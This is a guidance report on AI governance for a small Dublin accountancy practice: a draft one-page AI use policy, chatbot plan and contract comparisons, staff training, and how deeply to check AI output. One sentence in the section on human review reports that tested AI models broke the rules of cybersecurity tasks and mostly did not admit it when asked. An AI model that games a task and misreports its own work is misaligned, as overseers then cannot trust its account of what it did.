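The partners could ban all uses of AI except those they approve, or allow all but a few. A general ban seems safer, but an accountant would need permission to use AI even to shorten a paragraph. *What Do AI Standards Mean for Small and Medium Enterprises?*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that engaging with staff's unapproved use is likely to be more productive than clamping down on it. It makes sense for the practice to allow ordinary drafting and summarising, require permission for new tools, and bar AI from acting unsupervised on confidential data.

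Rules that allow some uses and forbid others are easy to misread. Hwang and colleagues collected AI policies from clients and asked 100 freelancers what the policies allowed. The freelancers tended to think that policies forbidding AI or limiting it to minor tasks allowed more than the client intended, and that policies encouraging AI in most or all of the work allowed less. For specific tasks, their interpretations differed most from the client's intent when the client allowed AI for only some of the work.

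One reason was that the freelancers and clients disagreed about what counted as minor. The freelancers considered drafting an email minor, but the clients considered it major if the email went to a customer. Many policies also relied on phrases such as "common sense" or banned AI for "sensitive topics" without defining them. The researchers recommend listing examples of permitted and prohibited uses. The practice's policy should therefore name tasks and documents, and avoid words such as "minor" and "sensitive".

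Permission has to come quickly or staff will stop asking for it. Three working days seems a reasonable time for a partner with client work to reply.

If the practice switches on an agent, it should also write the agent's purpose into the software's settings. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to prepare client messages for an invented Hong Kong wealth management platform. When its configuration included a purpose, the agent refused six successive requests to add more recipients and found every ambiguity the researchers had planted in the records. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a constructed test, so the office manager should still approve each invoice reminder.

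### Checks, clients and mistakes

The policy has to name who is responsible for each piece of work. The simplest choice is whoever sends it, because that person is the last to see it. But a trainee may not recognise an invented tax rule, so a qualified accountant should check any tax rule or figure before a client relies on it. The policy has to make this check an explicit duty. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a global study of 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, found that 66% of employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it and 56% said AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

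The practice could tell clients each time it uses AI, only when they ask, or once in the engagement letter that sets out the terms of its work. Clients and suppliers often have different expectations about disclosure. In the surveys by Hwang and colleagues, 26% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer that they had used AI, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Nearly two thirds of the freelancers believed that clients could usually spot AI, while the clients rated their own ability to do so at just over 3 out of 5.

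A sentence in the engagement letter covers routine use of AI, and staff can add a note if AI drafted most of a report or piece of advice. The practice's 400 clients would soon ignore a notice on every email. Anyone asked directly about AI use should answer honestly.

The partners have to choose between deterring mistakes and hearing about them. Freelancers who broke clients' bans on AI saw a reason to stay silent, since admitting it would only confirm what they had done. Because the firm has 72 hours to report some data breaches, failing to report a mistake is worse than making one. The policy should promise that nobody will face discipline for an honest mistake they report the same day.

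The tools change too fast for the partners to review the policy only once a year. Reviewing it every six months is more realistic, with an extra review after a serious mistake.

### The practice's one-page policy

The first draft could read as follows.

> **AI use policy, version 1**
>
> Owner: partner A. Approved by: partners A and B. In force from: 11 January 2027. Next review: 12 July 2027.
>
> 1. These rules apply to everyone who works here, including the partners and temporary staff. They cover any tool or software feature that writes, summarises, transcribes, ranks or acts for you, on any device you use for work.
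> 2. The office manager keeps the AI register, which lists the tools you may use and the data each may receive. The office manager may suspend any tool, including one a partner uses, until both partners agree to restore it.
> 3. You may put public information into any AI tool. Put the practice's own information only into tools on the register. Put information about a client, employee or job applicant only into tools marked "client data", even if you have removed the name, when somebody could still recognise the person.
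> 4. Within rule 3, you may use AI to draft, summarise, translate and find ideas. Ask partner A before you put non-public information into a tool that is not on the register, use a new AI feature in software we already have, or connect AI to our email or files. Partner A will answer within three working days. Do not go ahead without approval.
> 5. Ask partner A before you let AI do anything that no person checks first. AI may not rank people, or act by itself on information about a client, employee or job applicant, unless partner A has signed a sheet for that use.
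> 6. You are responsible for any work you send or file, so read all of it first. A qualified accountant must check every tax rule and figure against the original before a client relies on it. Mark a saved AI summary "unchecked" until somebody has checked it against the original.
> 7. We tell clients in our engagement letter that we use AI and that a person checks the work. If AI drafted most of a report or piece of advice, say so when you send it. If a client asks about our use of AI, answer truthfully.
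> 8. If client data goes into the wrong tool, or AI output misleads somebody, tell partner A the same day. Tell partner B if partner A is away or involved. You will not face discipline for an honest mistake you report that day. You may face discipline if you hide a mistake or keep breaking the same rule.
> 9. The partners review these rules every six months and after any serious mistake.

### Five incidents

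Suppose the payroll clerk pastes a client's payroll into a personal chatbot account again, three weeks after the policy takes effect. Rule 3 forbids this because the account isn't on the register, and rule 8 requires the clerk to tell partner A the same day. Because the practice runs the payroll on the client's behalf, it would normally have to tell the client without delay, and the client would then decide whether to notify the Data Protection Commission, the Irish regulator. The promise in rule 8 covers an honest mistake but not a habit, so partner A would also have to ask why the clerk still has no approved tool for the job.

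An accountant asks a chatbot to summarise Revenue guidance, and the summary includes a deadline that doesn't exist. Rules 3 and 4 allow the request because the guidance is public. Rule 6 makes a qualified accountant responsible for checking the deadline before any client relies on it, but whether they catch the error depends on how carefully they check. The "unchecked" mark lets a colleague who finds the summary in a shared folder months later see that it hasn't been checked. If the deadline has already reached a client, rule 8 also applies.

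The policy is harder to enforce against a partner. Partner B keeps pasting clients' figures into the paid chatbot, which has no "client data" mark. Rule 1 covers partners, rule 3 forbids the use, and rule 2 lets the office manager suspend the tool until both partners agree to restore it. But an office manager may hesitate to use that power against someone who decides their pay, and the threat of discipline in rule 8 means little to an owner. The policy will work in this case only if partner A backs the office manager. The partners should agree on that backing, preferably in writing, before they sign the policy.

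The accounting software might add a feature that explains unusual transactions. If the firm relied on a list of approved tools, the software would already be on it, and staff could assume that the feature was approved too. Rule 4 instead requires them to ask before they use it, and rule 2 lets the office manager suspend it. If the feature runs automatically in the background, nobody will think to ask, and the office manager might not find it until the next quarterly check of the register.

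The first draft doesn't address AI note-takers that clients bring to video calls to record and summarise the conversation. Rule 1 covers tools that work "for you", but these work for the client. Staff haven't chosen them or put data into them, so rules 3 and 4 don't clearly apply either.

It can still do harm. DPEX Network's *AI Ethical Breaches* warns that many suppliers of these recorders reserve the right to improve their own models with users' transcripts unless the user opts out, and that the summaries can contain errors. A client may share their own tax affairs with whomever they like. They have no right to pass on another client's affairs, and a garbled summary could later look like the practice's advice. Version 2 therefore needs another rule:

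> 10. If someone else brings an AI recorder to a meeting, ask who runs it and where the recording goes. Continue only if everyone present agrees, and discuss only that client's affairs. Otherwise, ask them to remove it. If you gave advice, confirm it in writing afterwards.

### Whether staff follow written policies

Staff can't follow a policy they don't know about. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026) reports 98 interviews at a software company between July and September 2026, 65 of which included a question about AI policy. Of those 65 people, 41 knew of no policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and 6 said they knew and followed it. Frequent users were hardly better informed, with 31 of the 36 unaware of a policy or unclear about its details.

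Verì did not establish whether the company had a policy, so it may have had one only on paper or none at all. The interviewees were also volunteers, and the question had no answer for someone who knew the policy and ignored it. In the study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 19% of employees didn't know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI, so any policy was unlikely to guide their use.

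Staff sometimes can't find the policy. Tech.co's *Employees Aren't Retaining AI Policies During Onboarding* reports that 28% of fully on-site workers and 38% of remote workers couldn't find their onboarding documents after the first week. Posting a one-page policy by the printer would avoid this.

Employees who know about a policy don't always follow it either. The University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 67% of employees in organisations that banned generative AI had uploaded sensitive company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools, compared with 56% where there was a policy on its use and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that bans may be ineffective and that policies alone don't ensure compliance.

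That comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because organisations that handle sensitive data or use a lot of AI have more reason to write rules. The percentages also appear to cover only employees who use AI, and a ban may stop the cautious ones from using it at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 employees use AI without any rules and a third of them upload sensitive data. If a ban cuts the number of users to 20 and two thirds of those upload sensitive data, the rate doubles, but the number of people uploading it falls from about 27 to about 13.

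Some people knowingly defy bans. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?*, five of the eight blind or low-vision software professionals whose companies disallowed generative AI used it anyway. By contrast, the freelancers surveyed by Hwang and colleagues planned to follow each policy as they understood it. The survey recorded intentions rather than behaviour, but the responses suggest that clearer wording would prevent some violations.

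There is some evidence that policies help. Nirschl and colleagues found that people whose employer had a policy knew slightly more about how ChatGPT handled data and used it for a wider range of tasks. But having a policy accounted for only about 2% of the variation in knowledge scores, and even people with one got fewer than 40% of the statements right. The type of policy made little difference. The data dates from around early 2024. Employers who write policies may simply be more careful about privacy, which could explain the difference in knowledge.

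The same survey suggests another benefit of having a policy. Among people without one, those who worried more about privacy used ChatGPT less often and for fewer tasks. The researchers found no such link among people with a policy. Clear rules may reassure cautious staff that they can use AI for ordinary work. That would help the practice even if the rules did little to restrain everyone else.

None of these studies compared the same small firm before and after it introduced a policy. Three months after its policy takes effect, the practice can make a rough comparison by repeating the anonymous questionnaire from its first search. It could also ask what staff would do in each of the five incidents. Twenty-five answers won't prove that the policy caused any change, but if several people would still paste a payroll into a personal account, the partners need to rewrite rule 3 or find out why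 staff haven't read it.

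## Choosing tools, contract terms and outside help

A firm with 25 users can't negotiate a large supplier's contract or inspect the supplier's computers, so its strongest control over an AI tool is often its choice of product and plan. Suppliers sell the same chatbot to individuals and to businesses under different rules on how the supplier may use the customer's data. The Dublin practice could give everyone a business account with ChatGPT or Claude for about €5,200 a year, which is less than an average client pays the practice.

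### Personal and business accounts

The most important difference is whether the supplier can train its models on what staff type. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, personal ChatGPT accounts, including the paid Plus and Pro plans, share data for training by default. Users can switch this off, but the change covers only new conversations. OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT Business data by default. A paid account can still be a personal one, as partner B's paid chatbot may well be.

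Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used to train on personal chats only if the user agreed. In 2025 it switched to training on them unless the user opts out, as Wheeler (2025) reports in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) also extended data retention to five years for users who allow training. The change did not affect Claude's business plans, according to Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a law firm's note.

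The table compares the personal accounts with the smallest business plans. Most of its information comes from Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* and OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*.

| | ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro | ChatGPT Business | Claude Free, Pro, Max | Claude Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on what staff enter | yes, unless the user opts out | no, by default | yes, unless the user opts out | no, unless the firm opts in |
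| Retention | until the user deletes the chat, then usually up to 30 days | the same; the firm can't set a period | up to 30 days after deletion; five years if the user allows training | the user can delete chats; the firm can't set a period |
| Firm's controls | none | single sign-on, two-factor login, basic usage figures | none | single sign-on, roles, spending caps |
| Firm's access to staff chats | none | not automatic | none | yes, and it must tell staff |
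| Choice of storage region | none for the firm | available to some customers | none for the firm | not among the listed features |
| Data processing agreement with the firm | no | yes | no | yes |

Single sign-on lets staff log in with their existing work account, so the contractor can manage access in one place.

The business plans lack some controls that matter to an accountancy practice. OpenAI saves chats indefinitely unless the user deletes them, and only customers on its larger Enterprise plan can set a retention period. Anthropic's *Can you delete data that I sent via Team and Enterprise plans?* describes the same restriction. The practice would have to ask staff to delete their chats about clients, perhaps every quarter, after copying anything important to the client's file. ChatGPT Business has no export function, so staff couldn't copy the chats in bulk.

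Choosing European storage also does not keep all of a firm's data in Europe. OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored* explains that the chosen region determines where content is stored, but not where answers are generated. If the region is outside the United States, OpenAI temporarily keeps a copy of every prompt and response in the United States to monitor for abuse.

### What 25 accounts cost

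Microsoft and Google sell their assistants alongside an office suite or as part of one, which makes prices harder to compare. The table uses US list prices before tax for customers who commit to a year. The totals for the practice are illustrative and use an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro.

| Plan | Seats allowed | Per person per month | 25 people for a year | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
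| ChatGPT Business, standard seat | 2 to 200 | $20 | $6,000 (€5,200) | chatbot |
| Claude Team, standard seat | 2 to 150 | $20 | $6,000 (€5,200) | chatbot |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot Business | up to 300 | $21 | $6,300 (€5,500) | assistant, on top of a Microsoft 365 licence |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard with Copilot | 1 to 300 | $23.50 | $7,050 (€6,100) | office suite and assistant |
| Google Workspace Business Standard | up to 300 | $14 | $4,200 (€3,700) | office suite and assistant |

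Microsoft launched Copilot Business at $21 (Microsoft, 2025) and later added the $23.50 bundle (Microsoft, 2026). The bundle costs only $2.50 more than Copilot Business alone, so a firm that uses Business Standard should ask for it before buying the add-on. Microsoft also offers the add-on for $18 until the end of December 2026, which would save the practice $900 in the first year.

Google has the lowest price, but the practice would have to move its email and documents unless it already uses Workspace. New customers get a discount on their first 20 users for 12 months, so with 25 users the practice would pay $3,528 in the first year and $4,200 in the second. Google's Plus plan, at $22, adds a tool for retaining and searching data, but the practice would have to ask whether it covers conversations with the assistant. Only Google's Enterprise plan includes software that blocks leaks and lets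 customers choose the region where their data is stored.

A ChatGPT or Claude seat costs about €209 a year, which a partner billing €150 an hour would recover by saving less than an hour and a half. The practice can start with fewer than 25 seats. OpenAI's *Managing billing and seats in ChatGPT Business* gives a monthly price of $25 per seat and warns that unused seats are generally non-refundable. Trying five seats for two months would cost $250 and show whether the accountants use them.

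The practice should first consider the AI assistant in the office suite it already has. The supplier already stores the practice's email and documents, so using the assistant wouldn't give client data to another company. According to *Microsoft Lowers Copilot Pricing for Small and Midsize Businesses*, by the IT provider Aldridge, Microsoft customers also have a free chat version that can't read company files. Aldridge calls this version limited as a business tool, but it may be enough to summarise Revenue guidance.

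### What a data processing agreement does

Under the GDPR, a firm that decides why and how to use personal data is a controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. The law requires a contract between them. Large suppliers publish a standard one, usually called a data processing agreement or addendum, which customers accept when they sign up.

OpenAI's addendum, in force since January 2026, covers the usual points. OpenAI agrees to use the data only on the customer's instructions, keep it secure, report breaches "without undue delay", and return or delete it when the contract ends. It publishes a list of the other companies that process the data. Customers have 30 days to object to a new one, but they are emailed about it only if they subscribe to the list, so the office manager should subscribe on the day of purchase.

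Much of the responsibility stays with the practice. It must have the right to send the data and must have told the people concerned. It is also responsible for settings such as retention periods, but ChatGPT Business doesn't let it set a retention period, so it must delete data manually to comply with the law. If a client asks for a copy of all their data, the practice must also search up to 25 private chat histories.

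Payroll needs an extra step because the practice is itself a processor for those 60 clients, and a processor needs the controller's authorisation before it passes personal data to another processor. The partners therefore have to check their payroll contracts, and possibly write to the clients, before the payroll clerk can use even a business account to look for discrepancies.

In its addendum, OpenAI also assumes that customers don't intend to send sensitive data, although a user might include some unexpectedly. The practice's files contain medical receipts, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Partner A should keep those receipts out of the chatbot even after approving it for other client data.

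Even with an agreement, the supplier may not pay for the practice's losses. The OpenAI services agreement of May 2025, which a newer version has since replaced, made customers solely responsible for checking whether output was accurate. It also capped most claims at the fees paid in the previous 12 months. On those terms the practice could recover at most about €5,200, less than a third of the €18,000 in the earlier illustration of a payroll leak. The practice should ask its insurance broker in writing whether its professional indemnity and cyber policies cover errors and leaks involving AI, and whether either has an exclusion.

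### A supplier check that takes an hour

The office manager can answer most questions about a supplier by searching its public documents for a few keywords. The estimated times below add up to 60 minutes.

| Minutes | Question | Where to look | Don't buy if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Is this plan sold to businesses? | pricing page, first paragraph of the terms | the terms are for individuals |
| 10 | Does the supplier train on our data? | business terms, search for "train" | it does, or each user has to opt out |
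| 10 | Is there a data processing agreement? | legal pages, search for "processing" | there is none and staff will enter personal data |
| 10 | How long does the supplier keep data, and who can delete it? | help centre, search for "retention" | nobody at the firm can delete it |
| 5 | Where does the data go? | processing agreement, search for "transfer" | it leaves the EU with no legal safeguard named |
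| 5 | Can we remove a leaver's access ourselves? | help centre, search for "remove member" | only the leaver controls the account |
| 10 | What can the tool open, send or change, and which features are on by default? | administrator settings, with the contractor | we can't switch off actions that nobody checks |
| 5 | How can the terms or price change, and what could we claim? | business terms, search for "modify" and "liability" | partner A won't accept the answer |

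Microsoft promises small firms that their data "remains private and under your control", and Google lists "Enterprise-grade security and privacy" for every Workspace plan, but the office manager needs the contract clause that makes the promise binding. If the manager can't find it in ten minutes, the next step is to email the supplier and keep the reply. The firm shouldn't give client data to a supplier that doesn't reply.

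ChatGPT Business would pass most of these tests. The addendum safeguards data transfers through either the EU's standard contractual clauses or a European Commission decision that the receiving country protects data adequately. Partner A would still have to decide whether to accept a copy of every prompt being held in the United States.

A single approved chatbot is better than one for public information and another for client work, even though a tool that trains on users' inputs or lacks an acceptable data processing agreement might still be safe for public information. If staff have two chatbots, someone will eventually paste payroll data into the wrong one.

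### Advice from people who also sell

Most small firms will ask for outside help with these choices. The practice's IT contractor is a managed service provider, an outside company that runs a firm's IT. It can create accounts, set up single sign-on, turn off unwanted features and remove the accounts of people who leave. If it can access accounts that contain client data, it is probably a data processor too and needs its own agreement.

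The partners can't hand the contractor their duty of confidentiality or the decision about which client data may go into a tool. The contractor also can't tell whether a tax summary is right.

IT providers often earn money from the products they recommend. Microsoft tells its resellers that every renewal of its main small-business plans "becomes a built-in Copilot conversation", and that bundling moves Copilot "from optional to expected". It also encourages them to sell training and support. Pax8's *Your SMB AI Opportunity Is Here*, written for the same resellers, opens with a question about whether their customers have invested in Copilot yet.

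An assistant inside the existing office suite may still be the practice's best choice, and a reseller knows the product better than the partners do. But a contractor who earns nothing from a free chat tool has little reason to mention it. The partners should ask in writing what the contractor earns from the sale, which option it would suggest if it earned nothing, and which settings it will change. They could also pay for an hour of advice separately from any purchase.

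Small firms also turn to their accountants, who have less to gain from selling software but may know little about it. In the German survey of tax advisers, most of the smallest firms said they never used generative AI. If clients ask the Dublin practice which chatbot to buy, it can describe what it uses and why, but it hasn't tested the alternatives.

Trade bodies such as CCAB-I know their members' professional duties and aren't trying to sell them a licence. But their advice tends to be general, and an office manager needs to know whether a particular plan is acceptable this month. A trade body could run the one-hour check on the ten most common tools every quarter and publish the results. That would save hundreds of members from repeating the same work, although each would still have to decide which data to enter.

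Little independent evidence exists on how well IT providers govern their own use of AI, but a firm can at least ask to see its provider's AI use policy. A provider that has no policy, or can't say whether its technicians paste customers' error logs into a chatbot, is poorly qualified to help the firm write one.

### What goes wrong after the purchase

A supplier can change its terms after a firm has checked them. OpenAI's *Service terms*, last updated on 13 November 2026, override the customer's main agreement if the two conflict. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company designate some models as "Covered Models", after which it may keep and review what customers enter into them, even if it had agreed to keep that data for a shorter time or not at all. An accountant who picks a new model from a menu could therefore unknowingly change how the supplier handles a client's data.

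Changes to terms can also affect staff privacy. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a log of changes to online terms, OpenAI changed its enterprise privacy terms in May to let administrators view, export and delete users' conversations. OpenAI's guidance for the Business plan still rules out data export, so the new power may apply only to larger plans. The partners should check whether it covers their plan before telling staff that their chats are private.

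The office manager can save a copy of the terms on the day of purchase and repeat the questions about training, retention and default features at each quarterly check of the register. That might take 15 minutes per supplier. It limits how long the practice relies on an old answer, though it won't catch a change the day it happens.

New AI features can also arrive in software that a firm bought for something else. In 2025 Google added its Gemini assistant to its Workspace business plans and raised the price of Business Standard from $12 to $14 per user a month, as ITPro's *Google Workspace is getting a Gemini makeover* reports. Thurrott's *Google Adds AI to All Workspace Plans with Small Price Hike* objects that most customers had never wanted to pay for AI. Firms that wanted it saved $18 per user a month, but the others paid 17% more and had a new tool to govern. The contractor should look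 for new features whenever a plan changes or renews, and switch them off until partner A has decided whether to allow them.

The most likely failure is that the practice buys business accounts but staff keep using their personal ones, which hold their old conversations. The practice may be unable to move those conversations, since OpenAI doesn't let customers who choose a storage region merge personal workspaces into the business one. Anthropic's Team plan can capture accounts that use the firm's email domain, but not those that staff opened with a private address.

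The practice could give everyone two weeks after the new accounts start to copy the prompts they want to keep, delete any client data from their personal accounts and confirm to the office manager that they have done so. Deletion is worthwhile even though it can't undo any model training that has already happened. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* gives 30 days as the normal limit for permanent removal, with exceptions for security and legal duties.

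When someone leaves, a firm has more control over a business account than a personal one. If the office manager removes a trainee from a business workspace, the trainee loses access immediately, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. A trainee who used a personal account keeps every client conversation in it, and the practice can only ask for them to be deleted.

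## Training staff and checking what AI produces or does

A business account protects a firm's data, but the chatbot can still give a false tax deadline. Someone at the firm has to catch such errors, which takes skill and time. The Dublin practice could train everyone in a two-hour session based on its own work, then focus its checks where an error would do the most harm. Agents need stricter controls because they can act before anyone has read their work.

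### What staff need to know for their own tasks

Koch and Wellbrock propose four levels of training for small firms that use agents. Everyone would learn what AI can and can't do, how to protect data and how to check sources. Staff would then practise on tasks from their own role, such as validating invoices. Anyone who supervises an agent would also learn to write test cases and review results, and whoever runs the system would learn about permissions, costs and incidents. A firm that teaches only prompting, which is how to word requests, leaves out most of this.

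Most people at the firm need only the general lesson and practice on their own tasks. The office manager and partner A also have to learn to supervise an agent, and the contractor can handle much of the technical side.

| Who | Likely use of AI | What they have to be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants | summarise Revenue guidance | find a condition or date that the summary left out |
| Trainees | draft notes and letters | recognise a question they can't judge and ask an accountant |
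| Bookkeepers and payroll clerks | look for discrepancies, once they have an approved tool | recalculate the figure without AI |
| Administrators | draft emails and notices | tell confidential information from internal information |
| Office manager | keep the AI register, supervise agents | read an agent's log and switch the agent off |
| Partners | draft proposals, approve tools | estimate what an error would cost |

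Trainees are the hardest staff to prepare to check AI output. An experienced accountant may notice that a threshold in the output looks too low, but a trainee has nothing to compare it with, and a course on AI will not teach what the accountant knows. This may be why 20% of SMEs in the OECD survey of late 2024 said generative AI increased their need for highly skilled workers, while only 9% said it reduced it.

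### A two-hour session

The practice would need some training even without the AI Act's duty on AI literacy. It could run the session twice, with half the staff each time, so someone can always answer the phone.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 15 | Everyone judges six AI outputs, some with a planted error, and writes down how sure they are of each answer |
| 10 | An accountant asks the approved tool about a Revenue rule and compares the answer with the original |
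| 20 | The group decides what the policy requires in the five invented incidents |
| 45 | Small groups practise on their own tasks |
| 20 | Everyone judges six new outputs, then sees the answers to both sets |
| 10 | A partner describes a mistake of their own and explains how to report one |

The 45 minutes of practice matter most. The accountants could look for a missing condition in a summary of Revenue guidance, and the payroll clerks could test a faulty explanation of a discrepancy. The administrators could sort ten documents into public, internal and confidential. All the examples should use invented clients.

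For illustration, the session takes 50 hours of staff time, plus perhaps six hours for the office manager to prepare it and two for an accountant to plant the errors. If the two partners would otherwise bill €150 an hour and the twelve accountants an assumed €90, the practice loses up to €2,760 in fees. For a small firm, that is enough money to justify checking whether the training worked.

### Whether a short course improves judgement

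People often leave a course feeling more confident, which is a problem if they haven't become better at finding errors. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, an analysis from October 2025, Pfefferkorn notes that lawyers in the United States kept citing cases invented by AI despite court orders, ethics opinions and professional courses on the subject. Dozens of new instances came to light after the American Bar Association issued a formal warning in July 2024.

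This doesn't prove the courses failed. More lawyers were using AI, so there might have been even more invented cases without the courses, and the analysis doesn't record which of the lawyers had attended one. But it is a good reason not to treat attendance as a safeguard. Pfefferkorn expects that even if every lawyer had to certify that they understood the risk, some would sign and then file an invented case anyway.

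The practice could use the two sets of outputs in its session to measure judgement and confidence separately. Suppose staff judge 60% of the outputs correctly at the start and are 70% sure of their answers on average. If they finish at 65% correct and 85% sure, the gap between confidence and accuracy has doubled from 10 to 20 percentage points, and the session may have done more harm than good.

Some of the outputs have to be correct, or a person who distrusts everything would get full marks. The second group should see the two sets in the opposite order, so that higher scores on an easier set aren't mistaken for learning. Twenty-five people judging six outputs give only 150 answers, so a change in accuracy of less than about ten percentage points could easily be chance. The practice could repeat the exercise with six new outputs three months later, when it sends out its anonymous questionnaire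 again.

### Why "a human reviews everything" fails

Many firms promise that a person checks all AI output, but checking can take nearly as long as doing the work without AI. Suppose an accountant needs an hour to read and summarise some Revenue guidance. A chatbot summarises it in five minutes, but comparing the summary with the whole original takes 45, so the accountant saves only ten minutes. A busy person who notices this will either stop using the tool or, more likely, stop checking properly.

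Larger companies have the same difficulty. Koch and Wellbrock cite research by Apostolou and colleagues on industrial companies that had built advanced experimental agents but couldn't put them into regular use because they had no way to verify the output. In many settings, human review was the only check the companies trusted.

Reviewers tend to trust fluent text. A trainee's weak draft usually contains warning signs, such as a clumsy sentence about a rule the trainee didn't understand, but a chatbot's weak draft usually doesn't. Omissions are even harder to notice, because someone who reads only a summary can't tell that a condition is missing.

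Bloomberg Law's opinion article *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes court filings with real citations and confident language but no sign that a lawyer had thought about the case. Checking each citation wouldn't have revealed the problem.

Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is a poor substitute for checking its work. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught all five models it tested breaking the rules of cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not acknowledge it when asked. Hacking exercises are very different from tax guidance, but a model's account of its own work is not independent evidence.

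### How deep a check should go

The practice can decide how thoroughly to check each output by asking how much harm an error would do and how easily the checker could find it. An error is easy to find if the checker can compare the output with something independent in a few minutes. For example, a clerk can check a payroll total by adding it up again. It is hard to notice that advice has overlooked an unusual fact about the client, because the output contains nothing about that fact to compare.

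| | Error is easy to find | Error is hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| **Error is cheap** | Read the output once (an email moving a meeting) | Compare one in ten with the source (notes of an internal meeting) |
| **Error is expensive** | Check every rule, figure and name against the original (a letter stating a tax bill) | Have a qualified person form their own view before reading the output, or don't use AI (advice on whether a client qualifies for a relief) |

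The Revenue summary shows how the numbers might work. All of the following are illustrative assumptions:

- An accountant's time costs €90 an hour.
- One summary in twenty contains an error that would change the advice.
- Checking only the rules, figures and dates takes 15 minutes and catches 80% of those errors.
- Reading the whole original takes 45 minutes and catches 95%.
- An accountant who works without AI makes as many errors as would slip through the full reading.

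The expected cost of a summary is the cost of the accountant's time plus the chance that an error reaches the client multiplied by the cost of that error. If an error costs €1,500, a summary with the 15-minute check has an expected cost of €45, made up of €30 for 20 minutes of work and €15 for the risk of an error (5% × 20% × €1,500).

| Cost of an error | No check | Rules, figures and dates | Whole original | No AI |
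|---|---|---|---|---|
| €50 | €10 | €31 | €75 | €90 |
| €1,500 | €83 | €45 | €79 | €94 |
| €15,000 | €758 | €180 | €113 | €128 |

On these assumptions, the 15-minute check pays for itself if an error would cost more than about €560, and the full reading does if an error would cost more than €6,000. Rule 6 of the practice's policy already requires the shorter check for anything a client relies on. The partners could add that an accountant must read the whole original if a mistake might cost a client or the practice more than €6,000.

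The result depends heavily on how carefully people check. If an accountant skims the rules and figures and catches only 30% of the errors, the check costs as much as it saves. The error rate also matters, because both thresholds halve if one summary in ten is wrong. The accountants can replace the assumed error rate with a measured one by recording in the AI register how many summaries they checked and how many contained a serious error.

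### Invented citations in court filings

Court filings provide the best record of this kind of failure in small practices, because judges publish their decisions and opposing lawyers have good reason to look for mistakes. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers $5,000 for citing six cases that an AI tool had invented. Fortune (2025) counted at least 139 filings with AI-invented citations over the following two years, including more than 30 in May 2025.

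Pfefferkorn studied 114 American cases between June 2023 and 7 October 2025 in which the court or the other side attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. The cases came from a database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains. Of the 129 firms and public bodies responsible for the filings, 65 were lawyers practising alone and 51 were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, so small practices made up 90% of the total.

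The legal profession consists largely of small and solo practices, so the 90% figure doesn't show that lawyers in small firms are more careless. The analysis doesn't compare each firm size's share of incidents with its share of court work. If small firms filed 90% of all court documents, they would be no more prone to the problem than large ones. They may still be at greater risk, because a lawyer working alone has no colleague to read a draft.

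The number of cases was also rising quickly. The same database held another 160 American cases in which people without a lawyer had filed documents containing AI errors, bringing the total to 274 by early October 2025. Fortune had counted 139 four months earlier, though the two counts may use different definitions of an incident. Pfefferkorn warned that the data was out of date almost immediately, and Charlotin added three more cases within days.

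The tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases, and 18 of those involved ChatGPT. Specialist products did not guarantee accuracy, since AI tools from the legal publisher Westlaw appeared in six cases. Five lawyers were responsible for more than one case, including one who was responsible for four within 30 days.

An invented case is one of the easiest AI errors to detect, because anyone with access to a legal database can search for its name. A two-minute search would have prevented many of these incidents, but nobody did one, often because a lawyer was overworked or trusted a colleague. A firm therefore needs to make it obvious whether someone has done the check. In the Dublin practice, whoever writes a letter to a client could put a link to the relevant paragraph of Revenue guidance beside each tax rule in the office copy. A missing link would show that somebody had skipped the check,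 and a colleague could verify the other links in minutes.

Accountants are less likely than lawyers to hear about their mistakes. No opponent reads an accountant's advice looking for errors, and Revenue might not question a return until years later, if at all. The lack of a similar list of AI errors in tax advice would therefore be very weak evidence that such errors are rare.

### Tools that small firms build themselves

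In the Pax8 survey that Constantin reported in October 2026, 67% of the firms that used AI had built at least one AI tool that was in regular use. Another 19% were working on prototypes, and 13% relied entirely on off-the-shelf products. Of the builders, 52% were developing automated workflows, 46% were building or testing agents, and 39% had connected a model directly to their own software.

These figures differ greatly from those of Bianchini and colleagues at the OECD, who found that about three quarters of AI users had only isolated, off-the-shelf uses. Pax8's respondents include mid-sized firms in four rich countries, and "building" may only mean linking an email inbox to a spreadsheet. Pax8 also benefits if small firms think their competitors are building tools. The 67% probably overstates how common such tools are in firms the size of the practice, but linking a model to other software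 now takes so little skill that an accountant could do it in an afternoon without telling anyone.

Formal, documented review is more common among builders in Sweden (45%) than in the UK (23%), but Swedish firms also build more. In Sweden, 76% of AI-using firms run a tool they built, compared with 54% in the UK. If the review rates apply equally to those firms, about the same share of AI-using firms in both countries, 42%, run such a tool without formal review. The American figure would be about 52%.

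In the United States, 41% of builders reviewed their tools consistently but wrote nothing down. Undocumented reviews can still be adequate, and in a firm of four people they may work until the person who built the tool leaves.

### Approving an automation or agent

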